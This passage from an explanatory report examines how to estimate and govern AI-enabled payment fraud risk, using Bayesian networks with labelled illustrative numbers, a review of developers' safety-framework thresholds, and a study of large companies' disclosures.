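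Researchers could draw evidence for these variables from tests of a model's ability to plan several steps and operate tools, the prices of criminal AI services, past counts of phishing attacks, and studies of how well staff training works. Some of this evidence is hard to interpret. Jackson and colleagues cite industry counts of about 275,000 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025, but these counts don't show how much of the roughly fourfold increase was due to AI.

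A variable with no arrows leading to it needs only a starting probability for each state. Every other variable needs a set of probabilities for each combination of states of the variables that can influence it. An outcome affected by three variables with four states each needs 64 sets, and researchers will seldom have data for all of them. Experts can fill the gaps with estimates. Each estimate is counted as a number of imaginary cases, which depends on how confident the experts are, and real cases gradually outweigh it. When new evidence arrives, software recalculates the probabilities throughout the network.

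Jackson and colleagues publish no probabilities, so the numbers in the following example are invented. It has two variables: whether a false request for new bank details is skilled or crude, and whether the clerk accepts it. Suppose experts think 30% of such requests are skilled, and that the clerk accepts 20% of skilled requests and 5% of crude ones. The chance that a false request succeeds is

(0.30 × 0.20) + (0.70 × 0.05) = 0.095, or 9.5%.

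The network also lets us infer causes from outcomes. If the clerk has accepted a false request, the probability that it was a skilled one is 0.06 / 0.095, or about 63%.

Suppose the experts' opinion counts as much as 20 cases, six of them skilled. The company then examines 30 new false requests and finds that 24 are skilled. The updated share of skilled requests is (6 + 24) / (20 + 30), or 60%, and the chance of success rises to 14%.

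To turn this into a risk threshold, somebody has to decide how much risk is too much. If managers have set the limit at 15%, the company is still just below it. But if they had counted the experts' opinion as only five cases, the result would be different.

| Evidence used | Skilled requests | Chance of success | Limit of 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 30% | 9.5% | Not reached |
| Experts worth 20 cases, plus 30 real ones | 60% | 14.0% | Not reached |
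| Experts worth 5 cases, plus 30 real ones | 73% | 15.9% | Exceeded |

The last two rows use the same 30 requests. Whether the company exceeds its limit depends on how much it trusts the experts. That judgement is easy to overlook when the results are precise percentages, but to use the network the company must at least write it down.

It can also show which defence would help most. If 60% of requests are skilled, halving the clerk's acceptance rate for skilled requests would reduce the chance of success from 14% to 8%, while halving the rate for crude ones would reduce that chance only to 13%.

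Jackson and colleagues use a much broader threshold as an illustration. AI would cross it by changing attackers' methods so much that defences fell behind, or by changing the threats rapidly or dramatically. The final variable could have states from "low" to "intolerable", each with a probability. A developer would then have to decide what probability of "intolerable" should delay a release. The researchers accept that society has to define what is intolerable, because statistics cannot.

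Their study is more a proposal than a test. They built only small illustrative networks and found no standard way to turn a model's test score into a probability. They point to successful uses of Bayesian networks for rare events such as ship collisions, but fraudsters, unlike ships' crews, may change their behaviour to defeat the forecast. They also warn that security companies' reports may exaggerate phishing to create demand, and that a network becomes obsolete unless someone keeps updating it. One check they recommend is to give a network the evidence from before a known incident and see whether it predicts the incident. Until someone does this for fraud, there is no good reason to trust a network's percentages more than the estimates used to build it.

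### Fraud in developers' safety frameworks

Many AI developers publish safety frameworks in which they set capability thresholds for applying extra safeguards to a model. Jackson and colleagues reviewed the cyber-risk sections of these frameworks as they stood in 2025. The sections from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Microsoft and others mostly concern attacks on computer systems, such as finding unknown software flaws or breaking into well-defended networks. A model could become very good at persuading clerks to change bank details without crossing any of these thresholds.

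Meta is the exception, because one of the outcomes in its framework is widespread economic damage from "scaled long form fraud and scams". In Meta's scenario, a model runs a scam from beginning to end, including winning the victim's trust and moving the money, for "significantly less" than criminals would charge. The emphasis on cost is sensible, because cheaper conversations make more frauds profitable. But Meta doesn't give a number for "significantly less", and Jackson and colleagues criticise such vague terms in several companies' thresholds. A scam in which a false supplier sends two emails might also not count as "long form".

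These frameworks are poorly suited to fraud because they concentrate on disasters. xAI, for example, defines a catastrophic event as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Business email compromise costs more than $1 billion a year, but this total is made up of thousands of separate losses, none of which would meet that definition.

Despite the omission, Anthropic and OpenAI ban scammers and report on them. But a ban comes after someone has misused a model, whereas a threshold can lead a company to add safeguards before release.

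### What large companies disclose

Companies that might lose money to such frauds say little about them in public. Saeri and colleagues examined 539 documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They recorded whether each company acknowledged any of the 24 risks in the MIT repository. A language model did the first round of coding, and people checked the result for every company and risk.

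| Companies | Acknowledged AI-related fraud and scams |
|---|---|
| 100 largest | 29% |
| 1,000 largest (estimate) | 11% |
| Finance and insurance, among the 100 largest | 52% (11 of 21) |
| General-purpose AI developers, among the 100 largest | 46% (6 of 13) |
| Trade, transport and utilities, among the 100 largest | 38% (3 of 8) |

The estimate for the 1,000 largest companies has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Among the 100 largest, fraud was the third most commonly acknowledged risk, after discrimination and the combined category of weapons and cyberattacks. An estimated 62% of the 1,000 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk.

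In a separate survey, experts had rated finance as extremely vulnerable to AI-related fraud, yet almost half of the largest financial companies didn't mention it. None of the 16 smaller companies from trade, transport and utilities mentioned it, although this group includes freight companies, which cargo thieves exploit. The sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was publicly traded when the researchers drew it in December 2025.

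A company's failure to report measures against AI misuse is weak evidence that it is unprepared. A bank may call back every supplier without describing this as a response to AI, and the call works just as well. A company can also mention deepfakes in its annual report and do nothing about them. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described some measure against AI risks but rarely said which risk it addressed. Saeri and colleagues recommend asking companies to state which risk each measure addresses, and requiring financial companies in particular to report on fraud. Investors could then at least see whether a company that acknowledges false payment requests also has a check for them.

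### Starting from the attack or from the asset

Most of these methods start from what an attacker might do. An analyst can instead start from what the company needs to protect, such as its suppliers' account numbers, and work out who can change it and what must happen before they do. The resulting checks can stay the same when fraudsters move from email to cloned voices.

It is hard to recognise everything that counts as an asset. A company might protect its suppliers' account numbers but let any clerk edit their telephone numbers. An attack tree would expose this mistake, because a call-back can fail if the number on file is false. It therefore makes sense to use possible attacks to identify the assets, then design the checks around them.

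AI developers don't control a supplier's record or a warehouse's pickup procedure, so they have to look for attacks in tests and in how people use their models. They may also learn of a new method before any single victim could, which can help companies decide where to be strictest.

Checks built around assets become outdated when a company changes its procedures. If the company gives an AI agent access to its bank account, a fraudster would then want to alter the agent's instructions, spending limit and list of approved payees, so the company has to decide who may change each of them.
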